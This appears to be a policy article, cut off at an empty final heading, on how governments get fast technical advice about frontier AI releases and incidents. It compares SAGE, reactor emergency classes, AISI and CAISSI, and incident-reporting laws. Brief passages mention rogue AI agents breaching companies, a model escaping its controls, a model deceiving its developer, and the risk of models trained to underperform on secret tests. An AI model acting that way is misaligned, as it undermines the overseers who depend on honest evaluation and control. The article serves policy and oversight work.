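# Fast technical advice to governments on AI releases and AI incidents

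## What fast technical advice is and who gives it

Fast technical advice is what specialists tell a government that has hours, days or a few weeks to act on a question its ministers and officials cannot judge for themselves. Governments have sought it during epidemics, reactor accidents and volcanic eruptions. They now need it for two kinds of urgent decision about advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The first arises when a company plans to release a frontier model, meaning a model at or near the highest capability available at the time. The government then has days or weeks to decide whether to ask for stronger safeguards, warn the operators of banks and power grids, or do nothing. The second arises during an AI incident, an event in which an AI system causes serious harm or nearly does, through misuse or through its own unintended actions. Somebody then has hours to decide what to switch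 off and whom to tell, and to work out whether the harm is still spreading.

In *Executive Order 14409* (2026), dated 2 June, President Trump directed national security officials to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities. If a model scores above a secret threshold and its developer has joined the scheme, the government asks for access to the model for up to 30 days before the first "trusted partners" outside the company get it. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan Liu for the Federation of American Scientists, explains the arrangement. Government testers get no early access to some models. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 as an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run. NIST, the US standards agency, lists an assessment of GLM-5.2 that government testers carried out when the model was already public.

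Officials get no such notice of an incident. The White House finished its voluntary framework for testing models in August 2026, weeks after rogue AI agents had breached companies, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*. A few weeks may be enough time to finish a framework, but an official responding to a breach needs advice that day. The White House had still not published the document on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders could not check what it provides for.

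### Where advice stops and the decision starts

Technical advisers inform decisions that other people make. The UK government's *SAGE Guidance* (2024) describes this division of roles for the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which gives British ministers a single scientific view in a crisis. Under this guidance, advisers use research, analysis and their own judgement to help others make sense of the evidence. Decision makers then combine that advice with other advice and their own experience, and good practice is not to base the decision on any one of these alone.

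If testers find that a new model can carry out most of an attack on a company's network, and that they could get past its safeguards in an afternoon, reporting this to the government is technical advice. The government's decision on whether to ask the developer for a delay also depends on the law, the downsides of a delay, and whether a rival's model with the same ability is already on sale. Testers may know something about rival models, but they have no special authority on the law or the downsides of a delay.

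In practice the line is less clear. The UK government expects SAGE to set out possible solutions with their advantages, drawbacks, logistical limits and costs, and to comment on options that others propose. An adviser who draws up the list of options has some influence over the choice, because ministers in a hurry may never consider an option that is missing from it. Under the guidance, SAGE should also report how many of its experts agree, where the others differ and why, and what makes the group uncertain. This is a partial remedy, because a minister who knows that a third of the experts dissented is better placed to look for the missing option.

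### What time pressure changes

Advisers who work quickly have less data and less chance to find their own mistakes. Some of the decisions based on their work cannot be undone.

The ideal in the British guidance is advice that scientists prepared before the emergency and other scientists have already reviewed. Real emergencies rarely match the preparation. The UK government accepts that SAGE will rely more on its participants' judgement when there is little evidence. SAGE reviews the work of its own sub-groups "as far as it is possible", and seeks outside scrutiny "where time allows". These qualifications are sensible, but they mean that outside review is the first check SAGE drops when the deadline is short, which is also when its advice depends most on judgement.

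AI testing faces the same time pressure. *Our First Year*, by Oliver Ilott and Jade Leung, then the director and the chief technology officer of the UK government's testing body, describes three methods. Automated benchmarks put hundreds of questions to a model and give a quick reading. In red-teaming, specialists in a particular threat work through scenarios with the model in more depth. Human uplift studies resemble randomised medical trials, in that people attempt a potentially harmful task and researchers measure whether AI improves their results. Only benchmarks are sure to fit into a few days, but they are the least direct measure of what a minister wants to know, which is what a real person could do with the model.

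Even the quick methods take a long time to prepare. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the company Scale AI and the US government's testing centre announced a partnership in February 2025 and published their first joint benchmark, a set of 600 chemistry questions called DualChem, in October 2026. Some of those twenty months presumably went on other work. Once the questions were written, Scale ran them on roughly 30 frontier models. A government that wants an answer in a week therefore needs to have commissioned the test a year or two earlier, before it knew which model it would need to assess.

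Errors in fast advice can lead to actions that can't be undone, whereas a scientist can withdraw a mistaken paper. A developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model once people have copied it, and a government cannot take back an evacuation or a missile launch. Too much caution can also do harm. A false alarm can needlessly empty a town or delay a useful product, and people may take the next warning less seriously.

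### The advisers

**SAGE and COBR.** The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) reports to COBR (Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms), the UK's crisis committee of ministers and officials. The Prime Minister's Office decides when to open COBR. SAGE has no standing membership. Its organisers choose scientists from government, universities and industry to suit the emergency. The government first used SAGE for the swine flu outbreak of 2009, according to the Institute for Government, a London think tank. Before that, ministers got advice from specialist committees or through the chief scientific and medical advisers. The government later activated SAGE for the volcanic ash of 2010, the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, the Salisbury nerve-agent attack of 2018 and COVID-19, when a group of epidemic modellers called SPI-M-O supplied it with agreed estimates. SAGE typically meets before COBR,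 and one person then presents its view to COBR, according to the UK government's *The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE)* (2020).

**The Government Chief Scientific Adviser (GCSA).** That person is usually the GCSA, who chairs SAGE, sometimes jointly with the chief medical officer in a health emergency. Harold Wilson created the post in 1966 for the zoologist Solly Zuckerman. The GCSA reports to the cabinet secretary and the prime minister. No statute defines the job, so holders have shaped it differently, as the Institute for Government's *Government chief scientific adviser* shows. John Beddington, who served from 2008 to 2013, called the role "a conduit for advice rather than a single opinion." David King went beyond that during the foot-and-mouth epidemic of 2001, when he met the prime minister at least once a day for six weeks and led in explaining the government's response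 to the media. Patrick Vallance held the post during COVID-19 and became chair of the UK's AI Taskforce in July 2026, according to Civil Service World's *Patrick Vallance to chair AI Taskforce* (2026).

**Nuclear-accident and missile-warning staffs** have even less time. After a reactor accident, specialists in reactors, weather and radiation estimate how much radioactive material has escaped or could escape, and where the wind will take it. Officials use the estimate to decide whether to evacuate people or keep them indoors. Missile-warning officers, such as those at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command, watch satellite and radar data and have minutes to judge whether a signal is an attack. Their experience is relevant to AI mainly because both groups have had to work out how to check an alarming result before anyone acts on it.

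**AISI.** The UK government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, building on an earlier Frontier AI Taskforce. Its mission was to "minimise surprise" from rapid advances in AI, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). The department tasked it with testing advanced systems, researching safety, and passing information between governments, companies and researchers. It evaluated 16 models in its first year and became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. By mid-2026 it reported more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and access to leading models before their release, which depends on the developers' cooperation. Its place in Whitehall may have changed since. It developed within the science department, and in July 2026 the science minister's post belonged to a "newly merged department", according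 to Times Higher Education's *McDonald seen as likely science minister amid reshuffle confusion* (2026).

**CAISSI.** The American counterpart has changed its name twice. The US government announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2023, according to the EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and MeriTalk reported that he promised to keep paying attention to security and to give innovators more room. By October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The last change fits a presidential order telling the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "AI". The order keeps the existing legal definition of AI, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026),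 so the new name does not mean that the centre now studies more powerful systems.

CAISSI does more than test models, and its duties don't all serve the same aim. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre is industry's main point of contact in the US government. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It also assesses systems from rival countries and represents American interests abroad against regulation that the government considers burdensome. Classified testing of hacking ability is separate, and under the June 2026 order the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models cross the threshold. A president who wants to know quickly how dangerous a model is to computer networks might therefore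 hear from the NSA, CAISSI, or both.

**Neither AISI nor CAISSI licenses models.** The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said from the outset that its institute was not a regulator, would take no responsibility for release decisions and would not designate any system as safe. Ilott and Leung repeated that its tests "are not 'government safety certificates.'" In the United States the agreements are voluntary. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) quotes a clause in the June 2026 order under which its testing provisions may not be read as authorising compulsory licensing or preclearance of new models. A test result therefore matters only if someone acts on it, for example if a developer repairs a safeguard, a security agency warns the likely targets or a minister intervenes. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists companies,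 national security partners and foreign counterparts among those with whom the institute uses its findings.

### The chain from trigger to review

Advice in all these settings goes through roughly the same nine steps. A trigger is a condition, set in advance, that starts the process. Review means checking afterwards whether the advice was right and arrived in time. The table compares the procedure for SAGE with what a government would need to do about a new AI model. The right-hand column includes some work that no government currently does.

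| Step | SAGE in an emergency | A new AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | COBR activates SAGE; the GCSA can call an earlier, precautionary meeting | A developer offers a model for testing, or a model crosses a set threshold |
| Question | Officials ask what ministers need to know | Officials ask, for example, how much the model would help an attacker |
| People and data | The secretariat finds experts and gathers reports | Testers get the model, and specialists with security clearance |
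| Estimate | Sub-groups analyse and model the situation | Testers measure abilities and probe safeguards |
| Check | SAGE reviews its sub-groups' work | A second team repeats or challenges the main results |
| Statement of uncertainty | SAGE reports its confidence and its disagreements | Testers report what they had no time to try |
| Delivery | The GCSA explains SAGE's view at COBR | Testers brief ministers and the developer |
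| Decision | Ministers decide | The developer decides on release; ministers decide on the government's response |
| Review | Standing SAGE down starts an evaluation | Testers compare their estimate with what happens after release |

AI differs most from the older cases in the decision row. COBR's ministers decide what the government will do about a flood or an epidemic, and SAGE advises only them. With an AI model, a company makes the most important decision, whether to release it, and often controls the data as well. An AI institute that briefs both the developer and the minister is advising two parties who may want different things from it.

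Throughout the chain, each further check makes advice more rigorous but takes time that the decision maker may not have. Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the American threshold and judges which models meet it, with no outside expert placed to catch an error, and proposes that federally funded research centres assess the standards. She concedes that this would add time, but argues that the delay is manageable because the centres already have the contracts, staff and secure buildings. Closeness to power also makes it harder for advisers to stay independent. Jade Leung was both AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser, and in September 2026 she became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, as announced in the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Posts like these help AISI's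 findings reach the prime minister quickly, but they also mean that a senior figure in the testing body works for the politicians whose plans a bad result would upset.

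## How advisers are called in and given a question

Advisers can start work only after someone calls them in and tells them what the government needs to know. British ministers and officials use their judgement to decide when to call in advisers and what to ask them. American reactor operators act on a list of plant conditions, within a set time. For AI, governments now have several triggers, but most of them only require a company to send in a report, without requiring anyone to advise on it.

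### SAGE starts when somebody sees a need

COBR activates SAGE. Under the UK government's guidance, COBR considers whether it needs SAGE when it first opens and again as the emergency goes on. Each official trigger is a need, such as a need for scientific advice on a decision that several departments share. No numerical threshold, such as a death toll or flood height, activates SAGE automatically, so somebody has to notice the need and raise it.

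The government often does not need to activate SAGE. For ordinary floods, for example, the Met Office and the Environment Agency already have the scientists. Stuart Wainwright ran the Government Office for Science, which supports the GCSA and supplies SAGE's secretariat, from December 2019 to June 2023. In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 12 October 2023* (2023), he recalled the government activating SAGE for only two floods, once when the Somerset Levels would not drain and once when the Toddbrook dam was at risk.

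The GCSA can also call a "precautionary SAGE" when a risk is growing and COBR has not yet opened. SAGE first met on COVID-19 this way on 22 January 2020, two days before ministers held their first COBR meeting on the virus. Officials had mobilised SAGE internally on 3 January, and it met again on 28 January. It is hard to say whether the 19 days between mobilisation and the first meeting were too long. Scientists had little to analyse in early January, but they also use meetings to find out which data are missing and who could ask for them.

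If an unknown chemical, germ or radioactive substance threatens the public, the UK Health Security Agency coordinates immediate scientific advice before SAGE is convened. Local advisory cells also normally start work before SAGE does, partly because eminent scientists are hard to assemble quickly.

Once SAGE is running, COBR commissions work from it. A policy cell inside COBR gathers options for ministers, and SAGE's secretariat carries questions and answers between the two bodies. SAGE may reply with an option paper or a scenario paper on how the emergency could develop. It wrote scenario papers for swine flu and volcanic ash. SAGE's members are busy volunteers and need COBR to filter requests. The governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland send their requests through COBR, which can pass them to SAGE, activate SAGE to deal with them, find help elsewhere or decide that a request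 is unnecessary.

### Reactor operators have a list and a clock

Operators of large American reactors sort emergencies into four classes, under rules that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) strengthened after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. In a Notification of Unusual Event, the mildest class, the plant may have lost some of its safety margin, but nobody expects a release that would matter outside the site. In an Alert, the plant has lost or may lose much of its safety margin, but any release should expose people to far less than the dose at which officials would act to protect the public. In a Site Area Emergency, systems that protect the public have failed or probably will, but dangerous doses should stay inside the site boundary. In a General Emergency, severe damage to the reactor core has begun or is imminent, containment may fail, and people outside the site could receive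 dangerous doses.

Engineers could disagree about what counts as "substantial", so each plant has emergency action levels, which are specific readings and events that put it in an emergency class. Many of these levels depend on three barriers between the fuel and the outside world: the metal cladding around the fuel, the reactor's cooling system and the containment building. The operator declares an Alert if the cladding or the cooling system has failed or is about to, a Site Area Emergency if any two barriers have failed or are about to, and a General Emergency if two have failed and the third has failed or is about to.

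The operator has 15 minutes to declare the emergency class after the instruments show that the plant has crossed a level. The shift manager on duty can make the first declaration without asking head office. The plant then has 15 minutes to tell state and local authorities, and it must tell the NRC immediately afterwards, within an hour of the declaration. In a General Emergency the plant must also recommend how to protect the public, so state and local officials should have both a warning and advice within half an hour of the instrument reading. State or local officials then decide whether to order an evacuation.

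### The secret American threshold

Under the US order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), a company can ask the government whether a model it is still developing is a "covered frontier model". The NSA director rules on the benchmark results after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's assistant for science and technology, and the head of the cybersecurity agency CISA. The scheme is voluntary, so the process starts only if a company asks.

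*Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that covered status depends on a model's cyber capabilities. A model that could coach a novice through making a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would therefore not set off this trigger.

Officials did not classify the framework that tells companies how to take part, but they kept it private. A White House official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that smaller and open-source developers mostly did not get to preview it, and that more than 25 organisations from the political left and right asked the White House to publish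 the framework. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed what remained unknown, including which models it covers.

Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from leaks. Sources told Axios for its *Scoop* (2026) that the framework covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". It excludes open models, so the Chinese model GLM-5.2 would fall outside it regardless of its hacking ability.

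There is a good case for keeping the test itself secret, because a developer who knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them, and an attacker could learn which abilities worry the government most. The case for hiding who is covered is much weaker, because companies that don't know whether they are covered can't plan for a review. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposes that officials keep the benchmarks classified but publish a simpler screen, based on a model's capabilities or the computing power behind it, and update it as the technology changes. Developers would then know when to expect a review.

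### Alerts and incident reports

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 lets advisers warn regulators without being asked. Under Article 90, a scientific panel of independent experts can send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The panel needs reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the law's conditions for "systemic risk". The alert must include the facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission may then demand information or evaluate the model, and since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. The Act sets no deadline for the Commission to respond to an alert.

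Incident reports come from companies. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, promise the AI Office an initial report within a fixed time of learning that their model was involved:

- 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model)
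- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

A power cut comes before a death, presumably because the drafters thought disruption to infrastructure was more likely to still be spreading, and so more urgent to stop.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. According to Counsel Stack's copy of the statute, a frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Members of the public can also submit reports.

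New York's RAISE Act, which will take effect on 1 January 2027, is stricter. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, and 24 hours to tell a law enforcement or public safety agency about an imminent danger, according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The clock starts when a developer determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so a company can't delay the deadline by investigating slowly. By mid-November the office had opened registration for large developers and the state's attorney general had announced an AI enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

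A weakness of both state laws is that developers mostly don't have to report an incident until somebody is hurt, whereas a nuclear reactor operator has to declare an emergency while the danger is still inside the plant. In New York, loss of control of a model, or tampering with or theft of its weights, counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A catastrophe also counts, but the law defines one as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe counts even if no harm results. California's definition also ties loss of control to death or injury, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's records and nobody was injured, its developer might have nothing to report.

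| Event | Who decides it has happened | Deadline | Who must then advise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency needing scientific advice across the UK government | COBR, or the GCSA for a precautionary meeting | None fixed | SAGE |
| US reactor crosses an emergency action level | Shift manager or emergency director at the plant | 15 minutes to declare; 15 more to tell state and local authorities; NRC within an hour of declaring | Plant staff, who must recommend protective action in a General Emergency |
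| AI model crosses the US hacking threshold | NSA director, once a developer asks | None public | Nobody named publicly |
| EU panel suspects a serious risk from a model | The scientific panel | None in the Act | The panel, through its alert |
| Serious incident under the EU code | The developer | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | Nobody named; the AI Office receives the report |
| Critical safety incident in California | The developer | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger | Nobody named; the Office of Emergency Services must review the report |
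| Critical safety incident in New York, from January 2027 | The developer | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger | Nobody named; the new state office receives the report |

California's emergency office may pass a report to the federal government, where CAISSI might see it, but the state's reporting rules don't require CAISSI or anyone else to tell the governor what the report means. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, describes how the state should triage reports as an open design question. If the office receives a technical account of a model escaping its controls, it will need to find someone who understands the account, and 15 days may already have passed by then.

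### Turning "Is this model safe?" into questions

Ministers will want to ask whether a new model is safe. Testers can't answer that in three weeks, and might not be able to in three years, because the question doesn't specify a kind of harm or anything to compare the model with. An answer such as "fairly safe" or "not entirely" wouldn't help a minister decide what to do.

The UK government's list of likely topics for SAGE is a better starting point. It includes how an emergency might develop, how likely each scenario is, how to improve monitoring, and the pros and cons of possible responses. Questions about possible responses are the most useful when time is short, because they begin with something the minister could do.

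Suppose a company offers the government a model on a Monday and plans to release it three weeks later. The government could warn likely targets, ask for better safeguards, or ask the company to delay or limit the release. Officials could then replace the question about safety with these:

| Question for the testers | Option that depends on the answer | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| In how many of 20 attempts can the model break into a copy of a typical bank's network without expert help? | Warn banks privately, so that they can repair weaknesses | Day 4 |
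| How many hours does a skilled tester need to get past the model's safeguards and obtain that help? | Ask the developer to strengthen the safeguards | Day 10 |
| How much more could an attacker do with this model than with models already on sale? | Ask the developer to delay or limit the release | Day 17 |

The warning has the earliest deadline because banks need time to act on it. The comparison with other models comes last because testers have to run the same trials on several systems. Before the work begins, officials should also say which answers would change their decisions. If ministers would warn the banks after one successful break-in out of 20, the testers can stop as soon as they see one. If they would warn the banks whatever the result, they should do so on the first day and give the testers other work.

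Narrow questions can cause advisers to miss other dangers. A team that spends three weeks on bank networks may never notice that the model is alarmingly good at biology. The American trigger has the same blind spot because its threshold covers only hacking. Officials can reduce the risk by adding one open question, such as "What did you see that we should have asked about?" Advisers also need to be able to send back a bad question, because a minister who asks only about the drawbacks of a delay won't hear about its benefits.

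Officials can prepare much of this in advance. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) published a guide written for the Government Chief Scientific Adviser (GCSA) and the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) on new infectious diseases other than influenza. It has about 16 pages of possible areas for SAGE to focus on and an agenda template. An AI institute could write a similar guide for a stolen model or a sudden jump in hacking ability, with blanks for the model's name and release date.

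### Automatic or discretionary triggers

An automatic trigger saves the time people spend deciding whether a case is urgent, but it also goes off when nothing is wrong. Suppose an AI institute sees 40 new models a year, of which two need urgent advice. A test that catches both, and wrongly flags one in ten of the others, will flag about six models, four of them needlessly.

Whether four false alarms are too many depends on the response an alarm triggers. Let *p* be the chance that an alarm is real, *C* the cost of responding and *L* the loss from failing to respond to a real one. Responding is worthwhile when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*. If calling six specialists to a meeting costs 1 unit and the loss from missing a real danger is 50, the government should hold the meeting whenever the chance is above 2%. If the response is a month's delay that costs the developer 25 units, the government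 should impose it only when the chance is above 50%. These numbers are invented, but the gap between the two thresholds is the reason to call advisers automatically and leave the delay to somebody's judgement.

The reactor classes work this way. After the Virginia earthquake of August 2011, the North Anna plant lost its outside power supply and declared an Alert, and about a dozen other plants declared Unusual Events. An Unusual Event mostly requires telephone calls and closer attention, so those declarations caused little disruption and no evacuations.

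Discretion over when to call in advisers has advantages too. If SAGE met automatically for every flood, its scientists would often repeat the Environment Agency's work. Discretion also lets a government respond to a danger that nobody thought to list in advance.

Its drawbacks were visible in Washington in June 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, forcing the company to remove them from public access, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Conner, who wrote the article, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but calls the result a licensing system without public rules. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* describes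 it as "arbitrary" and "post-hoc". Both are hostile commentators, and the Center is a political opponent of the administration. Still, the timing supports part of their complaint. Officials had until 1 August to set the threshold for covered models, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026), so Anthropic could not have checked its models against it in June.

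The reactor rules combine the two approaches in a way that AI institutes could copy. Operators who confirm that the plant has crossed an action level must declare an emergency, whatever their own judgement. They may also declare one if something not on the list worries them. For AI, a published capability screen or a report of a serious breach could trigger a call to a small group of advisers within a day, and a senior scientist could call them in sooner, as the GCSA can with a precautionary SAGE.

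Such a scheme would still depend on what developers notice. The NRC requires reactors to carry instruments, and the 15-minute limit runs from an instrument reading. Reporting deadlines for AI incidents run from when a company discovers an incident or has reason to believe one has occurred, so a company that monitors its models less closely will have less to report.

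## How advisers get experts, data and access to models

Once officials have settled on a question, they need experts who can answer it and evidence for those experts to use. Both are hard to get quickly. Officials tend to call on scientists they already know, and the best evidence often belongs to a company that has its own reasons for sharing or withholding it.

### Finding experts

Baroness Hallett, who chairs Britain's public inquiry into the pandemic, published her report on political decision-making (Module 2) on 20 November 2025. She found that officials had recruited SAGE's scientists through existing networks and had relied on people who could leave their ordinary jobs. Officials who need experts urgently will probably recruit this way, but people from one network may share the same assumptions and miss what someone from another discipline would notice. Relying on volunteers also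 makes it easier for senior academics whose universities keep paying them to serve than for hospital doctors in the middle of an epidemic or researchers on short contracts.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* says that SAGE gave high-quality advice at extreme pace but was held back partly by the government's failure to state clear objectives. The argument for wider recruitment therefore rests on what a broader group might have caught, which is hard to prove either way.

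A more practical argument is that experts get tired when the same people are called on repeatedly. Some scientists attended SAGE often and others only once, depending on the agenda, but the demand for advice still put an "exceptional burden" on many of them, according to the UK Government's *List of participants of SAGE and related sub-groups*.

Hallett recommended a register of willing experts from all four nations of the UK, which officials would refresh regularly through open calls for applications. She also wanted standard terms of appointment, with payment for people whose advisory work takes them away from their main job. The UK Government (2026) replied on 25 March that the Government Office for Science already keeps a register and would improve its selection process during 2026. Ministers called open calls a "longer-term ambition", because somebody has to assess the applicants and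 the register must stay small enough to use in a crisis. They also promised guidance, as part of a review due by 2027, on when universities, companies and other employers might get compensation for staff who spend a long time on SAGE.

The government's reply is cautious, but its worry about the register's size is reasonable. A register of 5,000 names is not much use in an emergency unless somebody has already sorted it. The government is also right that no register will cover every emergency, so officials will still have to find some people quickly. Neither point justifies delaying small open calls in fields where the register has few names, which the reply lists as an option.

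AI institutes have less of this problem because they employ their testers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with drawing top technical people into government on lower salaries than companies pay. Permanent staff can start the same day, but they can't cover every subject. A team of machine-learning engineers, for example, will need outside help to judge whether a model's advice on growing a virus would work. Many of the outsiders who know frontier models best work for the developers, which creates conflicts of interest. Others have no security clearance, and an institute that starts the clearance process when the model arrives probably won't have its expert until after the release.

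### Data that somebody else owns

SAGE's scientists also had to wait for data. In an internal paper published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, officials wrote that they set up data flows from many sources in Britain and abroad during the response. They still had trouble later with data ownership, sensitivity and availability. They recommended working out in advance what data an emergency would require and how to obtain and share it.

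During the volcanic ash crisis of 2010, industry held the crucial evidence. Eyjafjallajökull, a volcano in southern Iceland, began throwing ash high into the air on 14 April, and the wind carried it towards Britain. Air traffic controllers closed British airspace the next day. The international guidance was that pilots should avoid volcanic ash at any concentration, and for good reason. In 1982 a British Airways 747 flew into ash over Java and lost power in all four engines, and a KLM 747 did the same over Alaska in 1989. Both crews restarted their engines and landed safely.

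Zero tolerance costs airlines little when pilots can fly around a plume, but a great deal when a thin cloud covers half of Europe. Airlines cancelled about 100,000 flights in a week, disrupting some 10 million passengers' journeys, and the industry estimated its lost revenue at about $1.7 billion.

The Met Office could forecast where the ash would go, but it couldn't tell ministers whether a jet could safely fly through a small amount of it. The engine makers were best placed to answer because they knew their own designs and how earlier engines had coped with ash, sand and dust. Until then they had little reason to name a safe level, because a wrong number could bring down an aircraft and zero tolerance did them almost no harm.

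The closure gave airlines a reason to send up test flights. On 18 April British Airways flew a 747 with its chief executive on board and reported no damage. This was weak evidence, since the aircraft may simply have missed the ash. The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), the British regulator, brought together engine and aircraft makers, airlines, forecasters and foreign regulators to agree on a limit. On 20 April it adopted a threshold of 2 milligrams of ash per cubic metre of air. Aircraft had to stay out of denser ash but could fly through thinner ash with extra precautions, such as more engine inspections. British airspace reopened that night, five days after it had closed.

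In May the CAA loosened the rule to let aircraft enter air with between 2 and 4 milligrams of ash per cubic metre for a limited time, if the manufacturers agreed. The time limit makes sense if damage depends on the total amount of ash an engine takes in, because an hour at 4 milligrams would then do as much damage as two hours at 2 milligrams.

This was impressive as fast advice, but it is less clear how good the limit was. The experts who knew most about engines worked for companies whose customers were losing money every day. Forecasts of ash concentration were also very uncertain, so a pilot with a forecast of 1 milligram might have met several times as much. No aircraft crashed, but that could also have happened with a poor limit and a few lucky weeks. Regulators could have asked the manufacturers for a limit years earlier, since Icelandic volcanoes erupt regularly and the industry had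 known about the danger to engines since 1982. Britain did not list volcanic eruptions in its national risk register until 2012.

AI developers have less reason to hurry than the engine makers had, because they can normally release a model whether or not the government's testers have finished. In April 2010 airlines could not fly until the manufacturers produced evidence.

### What testers need from a developer

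An AI institute can buy access to most new models on the day they go on sale. By then it is too late to advise on the release, and the institute sees only the finished product. To assess a model beforehand, testers need more:

| What the developer provides | What testers use it for |
|---|---|
| A version without safeguards | Measuring what the model can do when it doesn't refuse |
| The version planned for release | Finding out how hard it is to get past the safeguards |
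| Computing capacity | Running many long attempts at the same time |
| Time with its staff | Fixing faults and learning how the safeguards work |
| Its own test results | Choosing what to repeat and what to test for the first time |

The version without safeguards matters because a refusal hides what the model can do. If a model declines to attack a practice network, testers learn that a safeguard worked once, but not what a criminal could do after getting past it. The version with safeguards should be as close as possible to the one the public will get, because the results may no longer apply if the developer retrains the model or changes its filters after the tests.

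Computing capacity can determine whether testers finish. Constantin (2026) reports in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* that AISI found two OpenAI tools could break its hardest hacking test in five hours. Running 20 attempts of that length one after another would take 100 hours, or just over four days. If the developer lets testers run 20 copies at once, all the attempts would take five hours.

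Testers can do most of this on the developer's computers, without a copy of the model's weights. This protects the weights, which are the developer's most valuable secret, but it also lets the developer end access at any time.

### What the voluntary agreements give

AISI has relied on companies' consent since it began. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that its pre-release tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities, which the developers could then fix. In the United States, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the government's institute in August 2024 that gave it access to major new models before and after release.

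But they don't oblige a company to hand over any particular model. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, points out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that a company will give access before release, disclose incidents, or act when public testers judge a model more dangerous than the company does.

### The American 30-day window

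Since June 2026, the US government has asked developers for up to 30 days of access to any model whose hacking ability crosses a secret threshold. An earlier draft of the executive order specified 90 days, but President Trump abandoned it in May, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

The phrase "up to 30 days" sets a maximum but no minimum. The period comes before the company's trusted partners get the model, so the government may get it more than 30 days before the public does. Officials also help to choose those partners. The stated aim is to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that the government could use this role against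 companies it is in conflict with. Tom's Hardware adds that the Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk and that Anthropic was suing to overturn the label.

Testers would get more done in 90 days, including studies with human volunteers. But Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. With a 90-day wait, the second model would have been ready for testing when testers were less than a quarter of the way through the first. A company might reasonably decide not to join a voluntary scheme with such a long wait.

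### Seventeen days without access

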